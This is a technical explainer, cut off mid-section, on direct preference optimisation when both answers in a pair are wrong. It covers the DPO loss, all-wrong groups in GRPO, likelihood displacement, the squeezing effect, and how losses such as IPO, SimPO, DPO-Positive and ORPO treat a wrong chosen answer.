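# Direct preference optimisation on pairs of wrong answers

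## Preference pairs in which both answers are wrong

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training, usually a late one, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. The training data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt (the question or instruction given to the model) and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training shifts the model away from the rejected answer and towards the chosen one. In the textbook case the chosen answer is correct, or at least good, but the procedure also allows pairs in which both answers are wrong. These answers can still be ranked if one is closer to being right.

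*Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the task of finding the shortest route between two points in a network whose links have various lengths. Suppose the shortest route has length 5, and a model proposes one route of length 8 and another of length 11. Both answers are wrong, but the route of length 8 is less wrong, so it becomes the chosen answer and the route of length 11 the rejected one. This is a wrong-over-wrong pair. A right-over-wrong pair has the route of length 5 as the chosen answer and either of the others as the rejected one.

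Researchers train on pairs of wrong answers because right answers are not always available. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Good answers can be too expensive to collect, as with PhD-level synthesis of scientific literature, or the task can be beyond any human expert, as with a unified theory of physics. Yao and colleagues add theorem proving and reasoning in languages with little training text. On tasks like these, a person or a model might still be able to tell which of two failed attempts is better.

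### From probabilities to the DPO loss

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi_\theta(a_h\mid x,a_1,\dots,a_{h-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $a_1,\dots,a_H$ are its tokens, and $\theta$ are the parameters that training adjusts. The product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so researchers usually work with its logarithm.

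Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) directly raises the probability of answers that the trainer supplies, so SFT on the route of length 8 would teach the model to give that route. Preference tuning uses both answers, in the hope that the difference between them contains information that neither contains alone.

To turn a comparison into something a computer can optimise, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a labeller picks answer $y_c$ over answer $y_r$ is then

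$$p(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability and converts zero into one half. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Let the reward of a route be minus its excess over the shortest one, so that the routes of length 5, 8 and 11 have rewards of 0, −3 and −6. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model then has a 95% chance of picking 8 over 11, and exactly the same chance of picking 5 over 8.

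Trainers usually want to raise the reward without letting the model drift too far from where it began. They measure the drift against a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is normally the model as SFT left it. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned that relation around and wrote the reward in terms of the probabilities:

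$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

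The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. The first logarithm measures how far training has moved the chosen answer's probability from its value under the reference model, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. A larger value of the positive number $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. The outer $-\log\sigma$ produces a penalty that shrinks as the first logarithm increases relative to the second.

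At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the length-8 answer by 2 and lowers that of the length-11 answer by 3. The difference between the two logarithms is then 5, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss on this pair falls to about 0.47.

The formula has no term for correctness. Its only information about quality is the label that marks one answer as chosen. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, human labellers supply this label. Yao and colleagues mostly use a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers.

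### Wrong answers, unverifiable answers and weak models

Research on learning without good answers covers quite different kinds of training data. In the most controlled version, the trainer knows that both answers in a pair are wrong. Yao and colleagues had models produce ten answers to each question, used the reference answer (the known correct answer) to discard those that were right, and paired up the rest. They concede that the scenario is contrived, but it gives the model no correct final answer to imitate, so a rise in accuracy after training needs some other explanation.

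Real hard tasks may have no reference answer, which makes this filtering impossible. When a judge ranks one attempted proof above another, both might be wrong, only the preferred one might be right, or the ranking might be backwards. These tasks motivate the research, but they are also the hardest to study, because it is difficult to establish whether training helped without a reference answer. Yao and colleagues list as a limitation that all their main experiments use questions with reference answers.

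In weak-over-weaker pairs, both answers come from weak models and the stronger model's answer is the chosen one, but a weak model can be right most of the time. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which supplies chosen answers in some of the datasets that Geng and colleagues built, scores 75.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. On problems of that difficulty, only about a quarter of its answers would be wrong, so at most about a quarter of the pairs could be wrong-over-wrong. If a model improves after training on such data, ordinary right-over-wrong pairs may account for much of the improvement. The result would still matter to anyone who wants cheaper training data, but it would be weaker evidence that models can learn from errors alone.

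### Measuring improvement

Yao and colleagues test whether training on wrong-over-wrong pairs brings the remaining wrong answers closer to being correct, makes more answers correct, and makes the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. A model can improve in any one of these ways without improving in the others.

Closeness requires a wrongness proxy, a task-specific score for incorrect answers. For shortest paths the proxy is

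$$p=1-\frac{|w_a-w_{gt}|}{w_{worst}-w_{gt}}$$

where $w_a$ is the length of the route in the answer, $w_{gt}$ is the length of the shortest route, and $w_{worst}$ is the length of the longest route that visits no point twice. If that longest route has length 17, the answer of length 8 scores 0.75 and the answer of length 11 scores 0.5. Higher is better, despite the name. Other tasks need other proxies. For a puzzle with three blanks, Yao and colleagues count the share of blanks with the correct entry; for a short biography, they take the share of its factual claims that retrieved passages support.

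They then average the proxy over the answers that are still wrong, so the average can fall even when the model improves. For example, a model that answers two questions like the one above with routes of length 8 and 11 has an average of 0.625. If training corrects the first answer and leaves the second unchanged, the average falls to 0.5. The average can therefore be interpreted only alongside accuracy, the share of all answers that match the reference answer.

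Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Yao and colleagues take confidence from the model's token probabilities, sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. If the answers in a bin have an average confidence of 0.85 and 55% of them are right, the gap for that bin is 0.30. A lower ECE is better. A model that is nearly always wrong can still have a low ECE if its confidence is also low.

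### When every sampled answer fails

Wrong answers also pose a practical problem in reinforcement learning. When a task has reference answers, a common approach is to let the model attempt each problem several times, check the attempts automatically, and reward the correct ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm for this, samples a group of $G$ answers to a prompt and gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then computes an advantage for each answer:

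$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives an exact expression for how the update depends on the number of correct answers. If $k$ of the $G$ answers in the group are correct, the size of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is largest for an even split and zero when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

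All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all of 16 independent attempts about 44% of the time. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports similar rates for Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics with 16 answers per group. Nearly 45% of groups were all wrong early in training, and about 35% were at the end.

Their remedy, LENS, uses the model's own confidence to separate the wrong answers in a group. The more probable a wrong answer was under the model (after an adjustment for length), the larger its penalty. Once the algorithm subtracts the group average, wrong answers with high confidence lose probability and those with low confidence gain it. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a single sampled answer from the Llama model was correct 56.63% of the time with LENS and 54.09% with plain GRPO, averaged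 over two runs, a modest gain that required no additional supervision. However, confidence does not measure how close an answer is to being correct. If the model is more confident in the route of length 8 than in the route of length 11, LENS penalises the route of length 8 more, even though it is the better answer.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, drop the group average and give every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1. With four answers per group, their model reached 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% with the group average. With eight per group, the figures were 85.8% and 81.7%, so larger groups remove much of the problem by themselves. The fixed penalty also treats all errors alike, so wrong routes of length 8 and 11 both receive −1.

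Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) order wrong answers by quality in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*. A judge finds the first mistaken step in each failed solution, and the reward rises with the share of steps that precede it. If the first error comes at the fourth of five steps, that share is three fifths. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.72% on nine mathematics benchmarks with GRPO and between 64.91% and 66.19% with partial credit, depending on the judge, although scores on some individual benchmarks fell. Chen and colleagues show the judge a reference solution while it grades, which is impossible for problems that nobody can solve.

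All of these remedies also depend on an automatic check that separates right answers from wrong ones. DPO needs only a ranking of the two answers, so if a judge prefers the route of length 8 to the route of length 11, DPO can compute a gradient even if nobody has found the route of length 5.

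## What DPO does to the probabilities of two wrong answers

Training lowers a loss by moving the model's parameters a small step at a time against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a single preference pair, let $u$ be the first logarithm in the DPO loss (for the chosen answer) minus the second (for the rejected one). The loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta u)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(v)$ is $-\sigma(-v)$, and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

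$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient combines an upward push on the chosen answer's probability with a downward push on the rejected answer's. Both have the same weight, $\sigma(-\beta u)$, which starts at one half on every pair. On the pair of routes from the previous section, where $u$ reached 5 with $\beta=0.1$, the weight has fallen to 0.38. If $u$ had reached $-5$ instead, the weight would have risen to 0.62. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs whose order the model has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight can make the model's text degenerate.

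The weight depends only on how far the gap has moved since training began, so a right-over-wrong pair and a wrong-over-wrong pair get the same weight if their gaps have moved equally far.

### The correct answer is missing from the loss

The loss depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio, so multiplying both by the same number doesn't change it. A model that gives the less wrong answer a probability of 0.5 and the more wrong one 0.05 has the same loss as a model that gives them 0.1 and 0.01. The remaining probability is 0.45 in the first model and 0.89 in the second, and the loss is the same whether it goes to the correct answer or to nonsense.

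*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) includes a lemma about models that minimise the DPO loss. If we multiply such a model's probabilities for all the answers in the data by the same factor, and spread the remaining probability over the other answers in any way, the new model also minimises the loss.

If the routes of length 5, 8 and 11 have rewards of 0, −3 and −6, and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $1$, $e^{-30}$ and $e^{-60}$ before rescaling. Nearly all the probability then goes to the correct route, which has length 5. But a model that puts nearly all the probability on the route of length 8 can fit the comparisons between 8 and 11 equally well. Comparisons involving the route of length 5 would distinguish these models, but wrong-over-wrong data contain none.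 The final probabilities therefore depend on the path that training takes, which depends on how the model computes its probabilities.

### An example with four answers

A language model computes scores called logits, $z_i$, and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose a question has only four possible answers and training can adjust each answer's logit independently. Answer C is correct, and A, B and D are wrong, with A less wrong than B. In the preference pair, A is the chosen answer and B is the rejected one.

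A gradient step that raises $\log\pi_A$ changes A's logit in proportion to $1-\pi_A$ and every other logit $i$ in proportion to $-\pi_i$. A step that lowers $\log\pi_B$ changes B's logit in proportion to $-(1-\pi_B)$ and every other logit in proportion to $+\pi_i$. When DPO adds the two, the $\pi_i$ terms cancel, so A's logit rises, B's falls by the same amount, and C's and D's don't change. The probabilities of C and D still change, because all four must sum to one. The table shows what happens when A's logit rises by 1 and B's falls by 1.

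| Starting point | | C (correct) | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | D (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more probable than B | before | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| | after | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| B more probable than A | before | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| | after | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The same update on the same pair makes the correct answer less likely in one case and more likely in the other. If $s$ is the size of the shift in each logit, then

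$$\frac{d\log\pi_C}{ds}=\pi_B-\pi_A$$

so C gains at first only if B was more probable than A. When A is the more common error, the probability it gains exceeds what B gives up, and C and D pay the difference.

Even when C rises at first, further training lowers it once A has overtaken B. In the lower half of the table, C peaks at a shift of about 0.9, is back to 0.20 at about 1.8, and has fallen to 0.09 by 3. D rises and falls in exact proportion to C, because nothing in the pair distinguishes the correct answer from any other answer outside the pair.

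The SFT loss on A is $-\log\pi_A$, which reaches its minimum only when A has a probability of 1, so SFT run to convergence drives C to zero. (C can still rise for the first few steps if B starts at 0.6, because SFT lowers the logits of the most probable competitors fastest.) DPO on this one pair would also end with A near 1 if it ran for long enough with independent logits, but the DPO loss does not require that outcome. Where a change to one answer can affect another's logit, training can lower the DPO loss while C's probability rises.

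### What shared parameters change

In a real model, one network computes the probabilities of all answers, so a training step on A and B also changes the logits for C. Real answers are also long, and a solution with a log-probability of −100 is so unlikely that changing its probability barely affects the probability left for other answers. The rule from the four-answer example therefore has almost no direct effect at the level of whole answers. It matters more at individual tokens, where A and B first differ and the alternatives have sizeable probabilities.

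Kim and colleagues trained a language model on one pair of answers for one gradient step. The probability of the chosen answer rose, that of the rejected answer fell, and those of unrelated answers hardly changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. According to their theorem, such a step leaves the probability of every unseen answer exactly unchanged. The four-answer example contradicts this, though the theorem is a close approximation for long, unrelated answers. The theorem also does not account for the similar answer's rise, which they attribute to how the model represents language.

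Generalisation of this kind can overturn the rule in either direction. Suppose the route of length 8 is preferred to the route of length 11 because it comes from adding the link lengths more carefully. A step that favours it may make the model add more carefully in general and so raise the probability of the correct route, even if length 8 was already the more common error. If the two attempts differ mainly in wording, the same step may strengthen a habit of style and leave the probability of the correct route unchanged, or lower it.

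### Likelihood displacement

Shared parameters also allow the chosen answer to lose probability. This cannot happen in the four-answer example, because $\log\pi_A$ grows at a rate of $1-\pi_A+\pi_B$, which is never negative, but it is common in real DPO runs. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers the preference loss but the average log-probability of the chosen answers ends up below its starting value. The paper calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse answers.

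Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long answers or large datasets when DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answer. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a round of SFT, they trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for 100 steps of DPO on a pair such as "No" over "Never". In OLMo 1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at one point in training, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were variants such as lowercase "yes".

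These figures are the largest drops between any two steps. The step-by-step results are less alarming, because the shift to an opposite meaning was real but mostly brief in these runs. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but after 25 steps the largest gain was 0.90, for lowercase "no". In Llama runs where "Sure" was preferred over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39 at some point, but after 100 steps it was well above its starting value.

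Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the last layer. This layer holds a vector $W_i$ for each token $i$ and computes the token's logit as the inner product of $W_i$ with the hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far. They prove that if the hidden state is fixed, the probability of a single-token chosen answer cannot fall, as with independent logits. If training can move the hidden state, DPO moves it in the direction $W_c-W_r$, the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. The logits then rise most for tokens whose vectors point in that direction.

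A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this can favour the wrong token. Let the vectors be $(-2,1)$ for "No", $(-3,0)$ for "Never" and $(2,1)$ for "Yes". Moving the hidden state by the difference between "No" and "Never", $(1,1)$, changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −1, −3 and +3. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 2, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" has overtaken both. The two negative words share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes that shared meaning and leaves a direction mostly unrelated to it.

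For longer answers the hidden states matter as well. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the hidden states that the model computes along the chosen answer, and $S_r$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_c,S_r\rangle-\lVert S_c\rVert^2$$

A higher score means more similar answers and, according to the theory, more displacement. The derivation sets certain coefficients to one, but only about 69% of them were even positive in the models Razin and colleagues checked, so the score needed an empirical test. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers to general instructions, by score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Groups with higher scores had more displacement, without exception, and in the groups with low scores the chosen answers gained probability. The number of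 edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. Length affects the score. If $S_r$ points the same way as $S_c$, the score is positive when $S_r$ is twice as long as $S_c$ and negative when it is half as long.

The similarity result is a concern for wrong-over-wrong pairs, since two failed attempts at the same problem may be very similar. Razin and colleagues observed the problem in safety training. They had the model they were about to train answer each of several hundred unsafe requests twice, and ranked refusals above compliance. For over 70% of the requests both answers were refusals, and a separate reward model picked the chosen one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, although the sole purpose of the training was to make the models refuse. When they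 trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length), the refusal rate rose.

Kim and colleagues point to interference between examples as another cause. When they replaced the single pair with a full batch, the probabilities of many chosen answers fell after one step. They argue that each pair alone would have raised the probability of its chosen answer, but updates for related answers in the batch lowered it. The single-prompt runs show that displacement can also occur without this interference.

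### The squeezing effect

If DPO makes both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, other outputs must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that the probability moves to the tokens that were already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect, and it arises because DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer.

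If training pushes one token down without pulling another up, gradient descent lowers that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest boost. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last. A step of size 1 changes them to about 0.957, 0.032, 0.009 and 0.002. The last token loses less than 0.01, but the first gains nearly 0.06, mostly from the two middle tokens, which training did not target. If the correct answer has the second token at this position, that token is now less than half as likely as before.

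Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple softmax classifier that the probability of the rejected option always falls and that of the most likely other option always rises. The remaining options tend to fall when the distribution is sharply peaked, and they fall further when the rejected option was already unlikely. The proof leaves out the pull on the chosen answer. Where both answers share the same preceding text, that pull cancels this side effect, as in the four-answer example. After the answers diverge, the rejected answer's tokens follow text that the chosen answer does not contain, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland leave the full interaction to future work.

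The experiments used Pythia and Qwen 1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, rephrased versions of both, answers to other questions, and random text. All of these eventually became less probable during DPO. Over the same period, the summed log-probability of the model's most probable tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen answers it trained on more slowly.

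Ren and Sutherland measured the probability of the most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the chosen answer. These tokens need not form a coherent or correct answer, and the sharper distribution may explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases after DPO. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern on pairs of programs. DPO made the tracked answers less likely and the model's top choice more likely, whereas SFT made the chosen program more likely.

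An experiment by Ren and Sutherland supports this explanation. Before DPO, they gave a Qwen model SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, so that DPO's push would fall on answers that were already likely under the model. This made the model slightly worse at first: judges preferred its answers to those of a model with ordinary SFT 47% of the time. After both models had four epochs of DPO, one judge preferred its answers 69% of the time and another 60%, and its favourite tokens had gained less probability than the other model's.

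Later work agrees that the rejected answer's starting probability matters. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers to which the model already gives low probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that sampling the rejected answers from the model being trained reduces squeezing, because such samples usually come from regions where the model gives high probability. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the geometry of the loss, because pushing down the rejected answer's probability makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

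All this fits the rule from the four-answer example, in which C gains probability when B is a common error, and suggests that the rejected answer should be a mistake the model often makes. A wild error from a much weaker model may be easy to rank below another wrong answer, but training against it prevents few errors the model would have made and may lower the probability of C.

### When the chosen answer deserves to fall

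In a right-over-wrong pair, a drop in the chosen answer's probability is directly harmful. In a wrong-over-wrong pair, the chosen answer is also wrong, so the drop frees probability for something better. SFT on the chosen answer would keep its probability up, as would losses designed to counter displacement.

Squeezing helps if the correct answer, C, is already the most probable. A model can be right more often than not and still produce two wrong samples for a preference pair, and a push against those samples may then concentrate more probability on C. If B is the most probable answer, the push moves probability to the second most probable, which may be C. In the lower half of the table, where B starts at 0.60 and C at 0.20, a push on B alone with a step of size 1 raises C to 0.28. But if A or D is the most probable answer, squeezing makes the model even more likely to give that wrong answer.

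Some evidence suggests that the push is useful in its own right. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the effects of DPO's pull and push separately. Early in training, the pull moved the model towards the desired behaviour and the push worked against it. Later, the push began to shape behaviour outside the training distribution, which may partly explain why DPO generalises better than SFT. The analysis concerns DPO in general, not pairs of wrong answers.

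Improving the chosen answers still seems to help, though not by much. Kim and colleagues replaced the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the best of several samples from an 8-billion-parameter model, as scored by a reward model. The model trained on the improved pairs won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. After another round of sampling and training it won 58.6%, but it had also received more training.

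Razin and colleagues came close to testing whether probability lost by two bad answers moves to a good one. They trained the same two models only on pairs in which both answers complied with the unsafe request. Displacement occurred, but refusal rates dropped, as they had with the full dataset, so the lost probability did not go to refusing. The reward model that ranked these answers was not a specialist judge of harm, so the chosen answer may not always have been the less harmful one.

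## How other preference losses treat a wrong chosen answer

The DPO loss controls the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so the chosen answer's absolute probability can rise or fall. Several later losses keep it from falling in order to prevent likelihood displacement. That is sensible when the chosen answer is correct, but may do harm when it is only the less wrong of two wrong answers.

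Let $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ be the logarithms for the chosen and rejected answers in the DPO loss, so that the gap is $u=\rho_c-\rho_r$. The losses below differ mainly in how strongly they raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. The predictions for wrong-over-wrong pairs are derived from the formulas, not from experiments.

### Losses that control only the gap

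Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the gap a fixed target. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed it to stop DPO from overfitting. If one answer wins every recorded comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so full optimisation drives the loser's probability to zero however large $\beta$ is. A dataset with one comparison per pair makes every preference look certain in this way. IPO uses a squared error instead:

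$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(u-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The target gap shrinks as the positive number $\tau$ grows. The gradient pulls the model towards the chosen answer and pushes it away from the rejected one with equal weight, in proportion to the gap's distance from the target. Both effects vanish when the gap reaches the target and reverse if it overshoots.

In the four-answer example from the previous section, C is correct, A is the chosen error and B the rejected one. IPO moves the logits in the same direction as DPO, but stops once the gap between A and B has grown by a target amount. With $\tau=0.25$ the target is 2, which the model reaches when A's logit has risen by 1 and B's has fallen by 1. If B was the more common error, C's probability has then risen from 0.20 to 0.25, close to its peak. If A was the more common error, C's probability has fallen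 to 0.13. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, and C ends at 0.13 even if B was the more common error. IPO can therefore stop before raising the less wrong answer lowers the probability of the correct one, but only with a suitable $\tau$, which is hard to choose without reference answers.

Like DPO, IPO leaves the correct answer's probability undetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show this with an example in which the data compare only two of three answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO limits the ratio of the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities, but not how far each probability moves from its value under the reference model. Displacement can therefore still occur, and Razin and colleagues observed it when they repeated their single-prompt runs with IPO.

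IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, so a preference for a route of length 8 over one of length 9 gets the same target as a preference for 8 over 11. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), this strengthens the training signal on pairs whose true difference is small. If many wrong answers are about equally bad, IPO will force large gaps between answers that barely differ in quality.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and divide each log-probability by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$:

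$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the amount by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. One term of the gradient acts to raise the chosen answer's probability, and the other acts to lower the rejected answer's. Both terms have the same weight, which is largest when the model prefers the rejected answer, but each is divided by the length of its own answer. The loss can fall without the chosen answer's probability rising.

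SimPO has no reference model, so its weight depends on how probable the two answers are now, not on how far training has moved the gap between them. The following weights assume $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, which Meng and colleagues used for the Llama 3 8B base model, and treat each of the four answers as a single token. The pair starts with a weight of 0.99 if B has a probability of 0.60 and A 0.10, but 0.60 if A has 0.40 and B 0.30. DPO starts at 0.5 in both cases. Since C gains only while B is more probable than A, SimPO gives more weight to the updates that help C. But the weight is still 0.73 when A becomes as probable as B, so training continues after C's probability peaks.

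Dividing by length can make SimPO lower the probability of an opening that both wrong answers share. In DPO, the gradient terms that raise and lower the probability of a shared opening cancel exactly, but in SimPO they cancel only if the answers are equally long. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, the upward term for each shared token is proportional to 1/200 and the downward term to 1/100, so the direct effect is to lower that token's probability. A less wrong proof may well be longer because it gets further before it fails, and SimPO would then make the correct steps at the start less likely.

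### Losses that hold the chosen answer up

A simple protection against displacement is an SFT term. Pang and colleagues (2024) add the chosen answer's average log-probability to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\right]$$

The DPO part of the gradient shrinks as the gap grows, but the gradient from the extra term shrinks only when the model gives the chosen answer a probability close to 1. Late in training, the model is therefore mostly imitating the chosen answer. SLiC-HF and CPO, which Meng and colleagues also compare, contain a similar term. When both answers in a pair are wrong, the model is predicted to become confident in the less wrong one, which would harm calibration as well as accuracy.

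DPO-Positive is more selective. Pal and colleagues (2024) had noticed, as Meng and colleagues recount, that DPO can fail to learn from mathematical pairs in which one token flips the label, such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 2 = 5. Their loss adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer falls below its probability under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\rho_c-\rho_r-\lambda\max(0,-\rho_c)\big)\Big)\right]$$

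While the chosen answer is below that level, the pull on it is $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the push on the rejected answer. Above that level, the gradient is the same as in DPO. The penalty therefore acts as a soft floor under the chosen answer. When 2 + 2 = 4 is chosen over 2 + 2 = 5, the floor protects the correct answer. When 2 + 2 = 5 is chosen over 2 + 2 = 7, it protects 5, and 4 can gain probability only from 7 and from answers outside the pair.

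With independent logits, the chosen answer's probability never falls below its starting value, so DPO-Positive would behave exactly like DPO in the four-answer example. The two differ only when shared parameters cause displacement, which is also when a wrong chosen answer might lose probability to the correct one.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merge SFT and preference tuning into a single stage without a reference model. They take $P(y)$ to be the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and define its odds as $P(y)/(1-P(y))$. The loss is

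$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r)}\right)\right]$$

The second term pulls the chosen answer up and pushes the rejected one down. The pull and the push share a weight that shrinks as the odds ratio grows, and each is divided by $1-P$ for its answer. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their models with 2.7 to 7 billion parameters. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $P=0.5$ for both answers, the second term contributes a pull and a push of 0.1 each, while SFT contributes a pull of 1, so the total pull is 11 times as strong as the push.

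Hong and colleagues added ORPO's push against the rejected answer because, in a model with 350 million parameters, SFT on chosen answers also raised the probability of rejected ones. The same could happen with two similar wrong answers, and training on the chosen one would then reinforce the mistakes they share. ORPO also has no earlier SFT stage that could use better data, so if every pair is wrong-over-wrong, the model imitates only wrong answers.

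### Losses that can lower the chosen answer

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) gives each answer its own target. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, train in rounds. In round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ produces several answers, and a preference model estimates how often each answer $y$ would beat an answer sampled from $\pi_t$. The loss for each answer is

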